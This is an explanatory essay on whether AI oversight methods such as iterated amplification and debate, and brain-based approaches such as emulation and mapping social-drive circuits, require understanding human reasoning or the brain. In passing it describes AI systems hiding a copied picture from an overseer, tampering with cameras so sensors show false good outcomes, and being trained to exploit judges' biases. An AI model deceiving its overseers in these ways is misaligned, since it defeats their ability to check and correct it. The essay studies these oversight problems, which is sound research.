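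Training can also change the J-space. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words like "honest" then appeared in the J-space even when nobody interrupted, and the model behaved better. This is encouraging for improving models, but it means that training on reports can alter the internal evidence researchers would use to check those reports. Psychologists who find that people can describe their mental arithmetic can expect the same of the next group of participants, but anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning, including for AI oversight, has to test it again after each round of training.

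## Whether iterated amplification needs an understanding of human reasoning

Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Most people can judge a short summary, but hardly anyone can judge a plan for a city's transit system without months of work. Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI on such tasks by assembling the judgement from many small pieces of human reasoning. It would use a lot of human reasoning, but whether it therefore needs cognitive science or even neuroscience depends on what we mean by understanding that reasoning.

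### How the scheme works

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a person, H, who trains an AI, X, to answer questions. Given a hard question, H asks several copies of X simpler questions, one at a time, and uses their answers to answer the original question. To compare two transit systems, H might ask which costs less, which serves more people and what could go wrong with each. H can split each of these questions again, for example by dividing costs into construction and maintenance.

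The researchers then train X to give the same final answer in a single step. The new X is a better assistant, so H can use copies of it to answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If every question splits into two and the cycle repeats ten times, an answer corresponds to a tree of about 2,000 small pieces of human reasoning. Nobody has to carry out the whole tree, because X has already learned to do the lower levels.

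People are slow, so the paper adds a second AI that imitates H. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers some questions with the help of X, and the researchers record every subquestion and final answer.
2. The second AI, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would do.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with copies of X.
4. X learns to predict the answers from step 3 without asking any subquestions.

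The standard for a good answer is implicit in what H asks and how H combines the replies, and there is no separate list of right answers. The standard includes value judgements, such as how much disruption a faster train is worth.

### Experiments without any people

In the paper's experiments, a short hand-written program replaced H. All five tasks had exact answers, such as the shortest path between two points in a network. In another task, X received a rule that sends each of 64 numbers to another number, and had to work out where a number ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule.

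The program split the task by halving the number of applications. To apply the rule six times, it used one question to find where the starting number ends up after three applications, and a second to find where that result ends up after three more. If the number of applications was odd, it applied the rule once more at the end. The program could look up a single application directly, so it could handle two or three before X had learned anything. Once X had learned to do those in one step, the program and X together could handle four to seven, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63.

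X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as an AI trained directly on the right answers. It used about twice as much computation per question but needed much less outside help. The researchers consulted the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, while direct training used tens of millions of right answers.

This was worth testing because the training could easily have failed, since X was learning from a target that kept changing and contained X's own mistakes. But we can't learn anything about human reasoning from the results, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. The program always had a valid way to split the question, and nobody could mislead it. A person might not know how to split a question about transit systems, or might combine good subanswers badly.

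### Examples of reasoning, and accounts of the brain

"Understanding human reasoning" could mean at least four things: having examples of it, knowing which kinds people can break into smaller parts, knowing when human judges fail, or knowing how the brain produces it.

The scheme needs examples, because H′ learns from records of what people did. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples than their experiments did. But examples are much easier to get than explanations, and H′ can learn from a person's judgement even when that person is wrong about why they made it, as people often are.

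Researchers can run all four of the scheme's processes without an account of how the brain works. Christiano and colleagues contrast it with inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI watches what people do and infers what they are trying to achieve. Someone who chooses the worse of two pension plans might have misread the fees, or might care more about convenience than money. To use such choices on tasks that are too hard for people, researchers would need a model of human thinking good enough to predict what people would prefer without their cognitive limits. More data wouldn't settle which model was right, because nobody observes those preferences. Iterated amplification avoids this problem by giving the person help and letting them do the reasoning.

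For now, researchers can learn much more about a human judge's mistakes by giving the judge questions with known answers than by studying the brain. A good enough account of the brain might predict when judges go wrong, including on questions where nobody knows the right answer. That would be valuable, but no current account comes close.

### Skills that don't come in steps

Whether people can split up enough of their reasoning is a much harder question, and Christiano treats it as central. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he writes that the scheme's scalability seems to depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning. The alternative is that some reasoning works but people fundamentally can't understand it.

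The 2018 paper gives some grounds for optimism. Organisations often do better than individuals, and copies of X should be easier to coordinate than employees, because they have no careers or rivalries and can work one after another. Dividing the work among copies also doesn't have to be efficient. X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10 percent better than one.

This last point is slightly overstated, because X imitates the group imperfectly and so loses some quality in each cycle. X improves only if splitting a question improves the answers by more than training worsens them. If working together improves answers by 10 percent and imitation then loses 10 percent of the result, X ends up at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of where it started.

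There may also be tasks where splitting makes the answer worse. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety, gives the example of a translator, who knows far more about language than they can explain and can use much of that knowledge only when reading whole sentences in context. For example, "they let him go" means that he was released if the story is about a police station, and that he lost his job if it is about a factory. A translator can tell which is meant, but a worker who receives only the words "let go" and a dictionary can't. Someone could write a rule for this phrase, but thousands of other phrases would need rules too.

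Christiano wanted to keep the pieces small because a long message can contain something that misleads or manipulates the worker who reads it. If workers receive only short, common messages, researchers have a better chance of checking that they respond sensibly. But workers also lose some of their skill when they don't get the full context.

Dai worried more about losing two other skills: understanding what a request means, and being helpful while leaving the user in control. Both depend on judgement that people can't fully put into words, so an AI built from small pieces might take requests too literally. If a company asked it to stop the flood of customer complaints, it might shut down the complaints address.

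Christiano proposed splitting tasks even though he accepted that this would lose some abilities. The AI could regain the ones it needed from outside, for example by learning to translate from texts and human experts. He also regarded misunderstanding a request as a failure of competence, which users can survive if the AI doesn't try to stop them from noticing and correcting it. Dai replied that the small workers would then add little to ordinary machine learning. Learning from experts also has the original problem, because pieces of their work large enough to include the skill bring back the risk of manipulation.

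Another possible reply, from the 2018 paper, is that X doesn't have to copy the steps. It learns only to predict the final answer, and may find a way to treat the problem as a whole. This makes X faster, but it probably doesn't solve the translator's problem. X is trained to reproduce whatever the group produced from the pieces, so if the group wrote that a sacked worker had been released from custody, X learns to write that too.

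Iterated amplification therefore requires some knowledge of which reasoning people can split into parts. It doesn't require a complete theory, because developers could test it on many kinds of task and use it only where it works. But they would have to know where it works before relying on it for questions whose answers they can't check. Cognitive scientists could help, since they already study which skills people can describe in steps.

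### Workers with one day to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that splitting up a task can replace long learning. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he imagines a system of workers who each live for one day. As he understood the plan, the AI would imitate people working for only a day at a time, because researchers couldn't collect enough examples of people working for a month. Each worker starts out knowing arithmetic and is clever enough to learn algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky asks how such a system could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes.

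The method is hard to explain to anyone who doesn't know calculus, and none of the workers lives long enough to learn calculus. They might still produce the design by following instructions they don't understand, much as a dog trained to press the right keys could run a computer program. But then the workers' good intentions would be no protection, because a worker who doesn't understand the design can't notice that someone is using it to do harm.

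Christiano agreed that good workers don't guarantee a good system. His plan is to start with weak agents that aren't pursuing anything harmful, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful aims, and repeat. He also agreed that the scheme can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected even people with little time to reach good enough answers eventually. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can split up cognitive work, and suggested settling it with experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

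Ought is a research organisation that set out to test factored cognition, its name for the idea that people can solve hard problems by splitting them up. Its *Factored Cognition* lists an early experiment from late 2018, in which 103 programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to somebody who had never seen the problem.

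The players started 40 problems and solved four. The organisers estimated that one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay used 48 hours of work in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so the low success rate wasn't simply due to a lack of time. Some players spent their full ten minutes reading what earlier players had written. Players got further when somebody had left them a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

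This is evidence against the scheme, but not very strong evidence. The organisers didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone, and most players had little practice at handing work over. The relay also passed the whole problem down a line, while the scheme splits it into separate parts. Players had ten minutes each, much less than the day the scheme gives each worker. The results support part of Yudkowsky's worry, since a worker who needs the whole session to understand the problem can't add anything to the solution. But the experiment didn't test what a large group could do with years to produce better notes, which is roughly how people invented calculus over many lifetimes.

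### Mistakes in a large tree

The longest relay involved 41 players and failed partly because one wrong line of code remained until the end. Large trees have the same problem. In an early test of factored cognition with a language model, EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, found that the number of mistakes rose as problems became more deeply nested.

Suppose each step has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong. A question that splits in two at each of four levels makes a tree of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 steps, and the chance that all are right is 0.99<sup>31</sup>, or about 73 percent. If questions split into five at each of three levels, there are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 steps, and the chance falls to 0.99<sup>156</sup>, or about 21 percent.

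The final answer may still be right when a step is wrong, because the step might not matter or someone further up might notice the mistake. But the scheme also trains X on the results, so the next assistant can learn any mistake that gets through.

Repeating each step helps a great deal if the mistakes are independent. With three workers per step and a majority vote, a step fails only if at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability

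3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The tree of 156 steps is then fully correct about 95 percent of the time, for three times the work.

Voting doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose all three workers are wrong together on 0.5 percent of steps, perhaps because the question is misleading, and on the other steps each is independently wrong 0.5 percent of the time. A single worker's error rate is still about 1 percent, but the tree with voting is now fully correct only about 45 percent of the time. Shared mistakes are a concern for copies of an AI, which all have the same training, and also for people, who share many biases.

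*Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* sets out these conditions more generally. A check has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, and repeated checks mustn't fail in the same way too often. The paper cites MAKER, a project published in 2025 that used votes among samples from a language model to complete a task of more than a million steps without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs one at a time. Without checks, an error rate of 1 percent per step would have made the chance of finishing practically zero.

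That answers the arithmetic impressively, but the puzzle is unusually well suited to voting. Every move had one right answer, so votes were easy to count, and the model had to carry out a known strategy instead of finding one. Three good assessments of a transit plan might all differ, and somebody would have to choose the best or combine them. If that person made a mistake 1 percent of the time, the final error rate would still be about 1 percent, however reliable the three assessments were. John von Neumann studied a similar problem in the 1950s, when he asked how to build reliable computers from unreliable parts, including the parts that count the votes.

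### When human judges fail

H is such a judge, and each mistake H makes affects more than one answer. Because the scheme has no other standard, X learns to give whatever answers people accept. If people tend to accept confident answers, training will produce confident answers, whether or not those answers are right.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argue that AI researchers can't find out how serious this is without experiments on people. They focus on debate, a method related to iterated amplification in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. They suggest that debate may work only if the judges are good enough, in which case honest arguments win and the judges reach conclusions they couldn't have reached alone. Below that threshold, training would reward whatever exploits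 the judges' biases.

Majority voting among independent judges has a threshold of this kind. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 25 percent of the time, so adding judges makes the result less accurate. Irving and Askell call the threshold for debate an intuition and note that it could differ a lot between questions.

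They proposed starting with people as both debaters and judges, because the AI of 2019 couldn't debate in ordinary language. Social scientists could then find out how well untrained people judge debates, whether training helps, and whether someone who judges well on one subject also does so on others. They modeled this proposal on forecasting research, which found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and that even brief training improved people's predictions a year or two later.

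In their own informal trials, the results depended on how the debate was run. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the single pixels they revealed. The honest debater usually won, but a judge could spoil the test by giving each side 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent details that quickly and an AI might not. In another trial, the debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson who had been present throughout believed the liar because they had misunderstood the question and the honest debater hadn't realised. Letting the judge ask questions fixed this in the next debate.

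Ought (2020) ran a larger test of judges who each saw only one small piece of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. One judge might see a subclaim and its quotations, while another saw only the main claim and the subclaims, and was told to assume the subclaims were true. Each judge gave a probability that the claim they were judging was true.

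There were 49 such arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed, so one weak step was enough to reject it. The results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' ratings for each step:

| A step passed if | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly the lowest rating was above 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
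| The 25th-percentile rating was above 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| The median rating was above 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The strictest rule probably worked best because most judges tended to believe what they read, so the most sceptical judge was often the most useful. Under this rule, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, so it could evidently tell some good arguments from bad ones. But Ought chose the rule after seeing the results. Choosing a rule in the same way for judges who saw a claim with no evidence gave 55 percent accuracy, although these judges were just guessing. The method's accuracy on new arguments is therefore likely to be below the 69 percent it reached here.

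The mistakes are more informative than the scores. Ought examined nine false claims that passed under a looser rule, and in eight of them the judges had not noticed that necessary evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which fits teenagers, but the critic meant immature adults. Other remarks in the review made this clear, such as a mention that one activist had finished college, but they were hard to fit into a short quotation. This is close to Dai's objection, since a reader of the whole review would have understood something that the quotations didn't convey.

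Later experiments with AI debaters have been more encouraging about judges who see a whole argument. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they hadn't read. People answered correctly 60 percent of the time without help and 88 percent of the time after two AI models that had read the story debated the answer. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI models than after advice from one. People who already held mainstream views improved more than the people who most needed correcting, which fits Irving and Askell's concern about bias.

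Judges also need enough information and time. Researchers for the Social Science Research Council observed people overseeing AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. They concluded that overseers need to know what a system can do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and have time to step in before a small mistake spreads.

Iterated amplification needs knowledge of when human judges fail, and research on people could help most by providing it. This is knowledge about behaviour, which psychologists get by giving people questions with known answers. The hardest part is generalising from those questions to the ones iterated amplification is meant for, where nobody knows the answer.

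### Seeing inside the trained AI

Even with excellent judges, training could still produce an X whose reasoning nobody can read. The records of H's work are readable, but X learns only to reproduce the final answers, and Christiano and colleagues expect it to reach them by some other procedure.

Yudkowsky imagines asking for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube, but hard to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as make the computer's memory give off mobile-phone signals. Christiano agrees that this is a hard problem. He hopes a more capable AI can oversee a weaker one if it can see enough of how the weaker one thinks, for example because the two share some of their weights. He calls this informed oversight.

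Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why a more capable overseer isn't enough by itself. The overseer rewards an AI for each action according to how good the action seems. This works only if the overseer can estimate the action's value at least as well as the AI can. Suppose the overseer wants original pictures, and the AI copies an obscure one and changes the colours. The AI has information about which picture it copied. Even a much cleverer overseer might have to search millions of pictures to find the original, and if the search fails, it rewards the copy.

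Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a more dangerous version. An AI predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and people use its predictions to look for actions that lead to good results. One action might tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The AI's internal state could contain information about the tampering, but the predicted pictures would look fine.

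Researchers would need AI interpretability to get at that information, and all the methods described earlier are relevant, including probes, patching and tests on networks with random weights. They would have to check that a probe had found what the AI represents about the cameras, and not what a person would believe after watching the pictures. The two agree in every ordinary case, so researchers can't use ordinary training examples to distinguish them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes later work at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Researchers there try to reason from a model's mechanism without trusting the input-output behaviour of the model or even of its parts.

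Research on human judgement can't solve this problem, because even a person with no biases and unlimited time would approve of the tampering if the pictures were their only evidence.

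## Whether enhancing, copying or imitating the human brain requires understanding it

Some AI safety researchers, including Yudkowsky, favour making people more intelligent (human intelligence amplification), because cleverer people might have a better chance of making AI safe. Other researchers hope to copy a brain into a computer, or to build AI with something like human social instincts. How much they would need to understand about the brain varies a lot, even between methods with the same aim.

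### Enhancement without a mechanism

Selecting embryos requires almost no knowledge of the brain. Geneticists compare the DNA of very many people with their test results or years of schooling, and combine thousands of tiny correlations into a score. A couple using IVF could then choose the embryo with the highest score. Suppose the score predicts 5 percent of the variation in IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the couple has five embryos. About half of the score's variation occurs between siblings, and the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

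1.16 × 15 × √(0.05/2) ≈ 2.8 points

In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the scores then available. A score that predicted 20 percent of the variation would double the gain, while having ten embryos instead of five would increase it by only a third.

The couple doesn't need to know what any of the genes do, but not knowing carries risks. A variant may be associated with longer schooling because parents who carry it raise their children differently, in which case selecting it helps less than the score predicts. The variant might also raise the risk of a disease. The children would take about two decades to grow up, which is a long time if the aim is to help with AI.

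Drugs work faster and need hardly any more theory. Doctors prescribe modafinil to keep people awake, although its US label describes the mechanism as unknown. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues combined trials and found that modafinil improved healthy adults' performance on cognitive tests by only about 0.12 standard deviations. Researchers can find a useful drug by trying it on people, but they have not found one with a large effect on healthy people's intelligence.

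### Reading and writing neural signals

A brain interface has to pick out particular signals or produce them, and the best speech decoders show that it can work with very little theory of what those signals mean. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported on a man whose speech had become very hard to understand because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). They recorded from 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech while he tried to say sentences shown on a screen. A neural network learned to predict speech sounds from the recordings, and a language model turned the sounds into likely words.

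On the first day, the system got 99.6 percent of words right with a 50-word vocabulary. After more training, it got 97.5 percent right with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and its user conversed through it at about 32 words a minute. The researchers needed to know where to put the electrodes, and that trying to speak produces activity there even when the muscles barely respond. They didn't need to know how the brain chooses a word or plans a sentence.

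In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying, getting up to 74 percent of the words right with a vocabulary of the same size. Even a perfect speech decoder wouldn't make a healthy person more intelligent, because most people can already say about 150 words a minute. To enhance thinking, an interface would probably have to read thoughts that aren't yet in words or put something useful into the brain.

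Putting signals into the brain has worked best for simple sensations. In 2021, Sharlene Flesher and colleagues stimulated the touch area of a paralysed man's cortex whenever his robotic hand touched an object. The median time he took to pick up and move objects fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues had tried the more ambitious task of improving memory in people with epilepsy. They fitted a model to the firing patterns in each person's hippocampus when the person remembered pictures correctly, then stimulated the hippocampus with the patterns the model predicted. Memory improved by about 35 percent.

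Hampson and colleagues could write a memory signal without understanding it because they copied one that the person's own brain produced on good trials. Copying can restore an ability or help someone perform at their best more often. It doesn't help with an ability that nobody has, because there are no good trials to copy, so somebody would need to know the neural code.

### Copying a brain from a scan

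Whole-brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a program. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this would require knowing what the brain's parts are, how they connect, and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, but not how the brain thinks. Similarly, someone can copy a book in a language they can't read if they can tell which marks on the page are letters.

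*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) is the best test so far of how much understanding a brain scan can replace. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated 127,400 neurons of a fruit fly's brain, using a connectome with about 50 million synapses. Other researchers' software had predicted from the scan's images which chemical each neuron releases, and therefore whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

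Every simulated neuron follows the same rules. Its voltage, v, starts at −52 millivolts, and g is the combined push from other neurons. With time in milliseconds,

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

When an upstream neuron fires, g changes by W times the number of synapses between the two cells. It rises if the upstream neuron is excitatory and falls if it is inhibitory. W is the model's only free parameter and is the same for every connection, so a connection with 100 synapses changes g ten times as much as one with ten. The change in g fades over about 5 milliseconds, and the voltage drifts back to −52 millivolts over about 20 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45, the neuron fires, returns to −52, and can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

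The model leaves out the neurons' shapes, the direct electrical connections between some of them, long-range chemical signals, and internal states such as hunger. Its neurons also fire only when something activates them, while many real neurons fire all the time.

### How many of the fly's predictions held

Most of the tests concerned feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the simulated sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made MN9 fire in every run. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 shuffled brains. The shuffled brains are a good null model, and they show that the result depends on the fly's particular wiring.

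They also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and checked whether the proboscis moved.

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis didn't move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent, which may be the source of the 95 percent accuracy reported in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. But a model that always predicted no movement would have been right about 92 types, or 87 percent. The more impressive result is that the simulation identified ten of the 14 types that do move the proboscis, with only one false positive. Of all 164 predictions that the group could test, 91 percent were correct. Excluding this experiment, the figure was 84 percent.

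Some of the predictions were new. Earlier work suggested that one group of taste neurons, which carry a receptor called Ir94e, attracted flies to weak salt. The simulation predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, but less than bitter-sensing neurons do, so that strong sugar could overcome their effect. Both predictions held in living flies.

Another result shows what a simulation can add to a wiring diagram. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The simulation predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the grooming neuron, and recordings from flies confirmed this. Someone reading only the diagram would probably have expected both groups to activate it. When the researchers silenced three inhibitory neurons in the simulation, the second group could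 activate the grooming neuron too. This suggests that the three neurons normally prevent the second group from doing so, although the researchers had not yet tested this in flies.

The failures mostly follow from what the model leaves out. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but not a simulated one. Phantom inhibits a second inhibitory cell, so activating it probably releases MN9 from inhibition. In the simulation, the second cell is already silent, so Phantom has nothing to switch off. Another cell type, Usnea, is important for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Blocking a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, a kind of chemical signal, had the same effect on feeding as silencing Usnea, so Usnea may send signals that don't appear in the wiring.

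The scan therefore replaced a lot of theory about how the feeding circuit works, but the group still needed the earlier research that identified which neurons detect sugar and which one lifts the proboscis. Without those labels, the group would not have known which of the 127,400 streams of spikes to look at.

### From a fly's brain to a walking fly

Other simulations get further by adding an assumption about what a circuit is for. Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome* describes a model of the fly's visual system that predicts the activity of 64 types of neuron and reproduces more than two dozen earlier experiments. The researchers took the wiring from a connectome and trained the 734 unknown parameters so that the network could detect motion. They had to know that this part of the brain detects motion, which is an explanation at Marr's computational level.

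In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a simulation of the whole fly brain to a virtual body, which walked, groomed and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that Eon had published code for the brain simulation, which is based on Shiu and colleagues' model, but not for the new part, the link to the body. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years.

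It is hard to tell how much of the behaviour comes from the brain if the details of the link are missing. In another experiment, researchers connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained the combination until it walked realistically. Worms have no circuit for walking on six legs, so the skill must have come from the training. Realistic movement is therefore poor evidence for an emulation unless researchers also test the wrong brain for comparison.

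The same problem affected a wave of demonstrations in September 2026, after the release of a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, the map has over 166,000 neurons, and programmers soon used it to play Doom. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code behind such projects and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. The fly that seemed to play Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had been trained on one song, made little use of what it saw, and couldn't play other songs. Some other projects added a flexible trained controller on top of the connectome, and that controller could have produced most of the behavior.

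Mineault also notes that flies' brains are very similar to each other and that their wiring drives much of their behaviour, whereas learning matters much more in a mammal's cortex. A map of someone's cortex would have to show how strong each synapse is, and a copy that could go on learning would also need the rules for how synapses change. Biologists have had the connectome of a worm with roughly 300 neurons since 1986, but Shiu and colleagues cite evidence that even in this worm, wiring alone doesn't predict well how activity spreads among the neurons.

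A human connectome is also still far too expensive. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap led by Mineault, estimates that one would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion with electron microscopes, mainly because people would have to correct the computer's tracing of neurons. Newer methods give each neuron its own molecular label, which light microscopes can read as a colour code. The roadmap suggests that a human connectome could cost less than $1 billion and take less than ten years if these labels make most of the corrections unnecessary.

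Jain and Lichtman (2026) propose in *From Pixels to Minds* that understanding a circuit should mean being able to simulate its activity, predict the effects of damaging it, and generate realistic new wiring. By that definition, anyone with a good enough emulation of the brain already understands it. These tests are useful, but a large language model's developers can already pass the first two by running copies of the model, without knowing how it works. Neuroscientists with an emulated brain would be in the same position, though they could at least study it with the interpretability methods used on language models.

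### Byrnes's learning and steering parts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, thinks that people could make AI safer by understanding a small part of the brain. He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It makes up about 96 percent of the brain by his rough estimate, and acquires nearly all its knowledge during a person's life. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its mostly innate circuits supply the rewards and other signals that train the learning part.

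The steering part can't recognise most of what people care about. Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, but no gene could have built a detector for important scientists. Byrnes explains this by proposing that the learning part contains circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, that each learn to predict one of the steering part's signals.

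Laughter shows how this could work. An innate circuit might make a baby laugh when something seems slightly dangerous but the baby is otherwise safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. A Thought Assessor learns which of the baby's thoughts come before the laughter. Years later, the Thought Assessor can respond to an awkward remark at a dinner party. The innate circuit could never have recognised the remark, but the steering part needs only the Thought Assessor's prediction.

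Byrnes wants researchers to work out exactly which innate circuits produce compassion, the wish for approval and other social drives, then give AI edited versions of those drives. He thinks neuroscientists have written thousands of papers about how the brain learns from rewards and almost none about what it finds rewarding. His approach also avoids the hardest part of interpreting a human brain, which is reading an adult's learned knowledge, because he considers that knowledge too complicated to read directly.

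Some evidence supports the division. Marblestone cites a 2023 study of mice that found a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if most of the brain's specific evolved instructions were there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send separate signals to different parts of a learning centre, which looks like a simple version of many separate training signals. But neither finding shows that Thought Assessors exist, and Marblestone says the details are far from validated.

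The plan also depends on what kind of AI people build. Byrnes expects human-level AI to learn continuously, as brains do, and not to be a scaled-up language model. Marblestone concedes that if language models are enough to reach human-level AI, Byrnes's account of the brain has little to offer AI safety. But it may still be useful, because developers also train language models with rewards and would benefit from knowing which rewards reliably produce kindness. However, a reward that makes a child kind over 20 years of family life could affect a model trained on text quite differently.

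### Mapping five brains for $150 million

*Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (Marblestone and Payne, 2025) proposed that the US government map five whole mammal brains in five years to find the steering circuits. The brains would come from a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies, so circuits that differ between the brains might explain the differences in social behaviour.

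They put the cost at $150 million, about $50 million for microscopes, robots and storage and $100 million for running the project. The first complete brain, the male mouse's, would be ready by the end of the second year. AI researchers would get a searchable map in the third year, and the remaining species would follow in the fourth. The budget depends on the molecular labels working across a whole brain, which nobody had shown when they wrote the proposal.

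A map might reveal less about social instincts than about other things. Much of the hypothalamus's signalling uses neuropeptides, and the fly simulation did badly on the cell that seemed to depend on them. Neuroscientists have known since the 1990s, for example, that prairie voles and their less monogamous relatives differ in where their brains have receptors for two neuropeptides, oxytocin and vasopressin. Two brains could have the same wiring and still differ in this way. Marblestone and Payne plan to label the main neurotransmitters and cell types, which would help, but the project would probably need to label receptors too.

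### What the roadmap proposes for interpretability

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* assesses eight ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer, including brain emulation, inferring the brain's rewards, and using neuroscience methods for interpretability. For interpretability, it recommends that AI researchers:

- try methods they have rarely used, especially ones from connectomics and from the study of dynamical systems, which describe how a network's state changes over time
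- study newer recurrent models, which pass a state from one step to the next and so suit those methods better than transformers do
- build networks that are easier to read from the start, for example by making connections sparse or arranging units in space so that related ones are close together
- use cognitive science to define what makes an explanation interpretable, such as how short it is

The roadmap expects fairly modest gains from applying neuroscience methods to AI. Neuroscientists designed many of these methods to cope with noisy, partial recordings, a problem AI researchers don't have. Some of the most powerful remaining methods are for recurrent systems, and transformers have no obvious equivalent of the state those methods track. The roadmap also says that AI researchers have probably already absorbed many of neuroscience's insights. It finds more unused potential in neuroscientists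 adopting tools from AI interpretability, particularly for studying models trained to imitate parts of the brain.

Their priorities are consistent with this. The projects they think deserve a large, coordinated effort within seven years are mostly about recording, mapping and simulating brains. They leave better interpretability tools to ordinary academic research.

### Too slow, or too useful for building AI

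The obvious objection to nearly all of this is that AI is advancing much faster than neuroscience. The roadmap reports that the number of neurons researchers can record with electrodes doubles about every 5.2 years, while the computing power used for AI doubles every six to ten months. Over ten years, the number of recorded neurons would grow about fourfold, while AI computing power would grow about 4,000-fold even at the slower rate. If Congress funded the five-brain project at the start of 2027, the project would finish at the end of 2031, and researchers would still have to turn the maps into a reward function and test it.

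Mineault and his co-authors reply that the pace of neuroscience depends partly on money, and that enough funding could shorten the doubling time for electrode recordings to two years. That would give a 32-fold increase in a decade, much better but still far behind. They and Marblestone also point to medical benefits, such as treatments for addiction and depression. These benefits could easily justify mapping brains, but they don't mean the maps will be ready in time to help with AI.

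The work could also help developers build more capable AI before anyone had made it safe, for example by showing how the cortex learns so much from so few examples. To limit this risk, the roadmap favors projects that improve safety without adding much capability. Byrnes's division helps identify them, because the learning part is more useful for capabilities and the steering part holds the social drives. But an open map of a whole brain would include both parts, and its creators couldn't control which one AI companies studied first.

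Both objections apply less to the interpretability proposals. Researchers can try a method from dynamical systems on a recurrent model now, without waiting for a new microscope, and will find out fairly quickly if it doesn't work.
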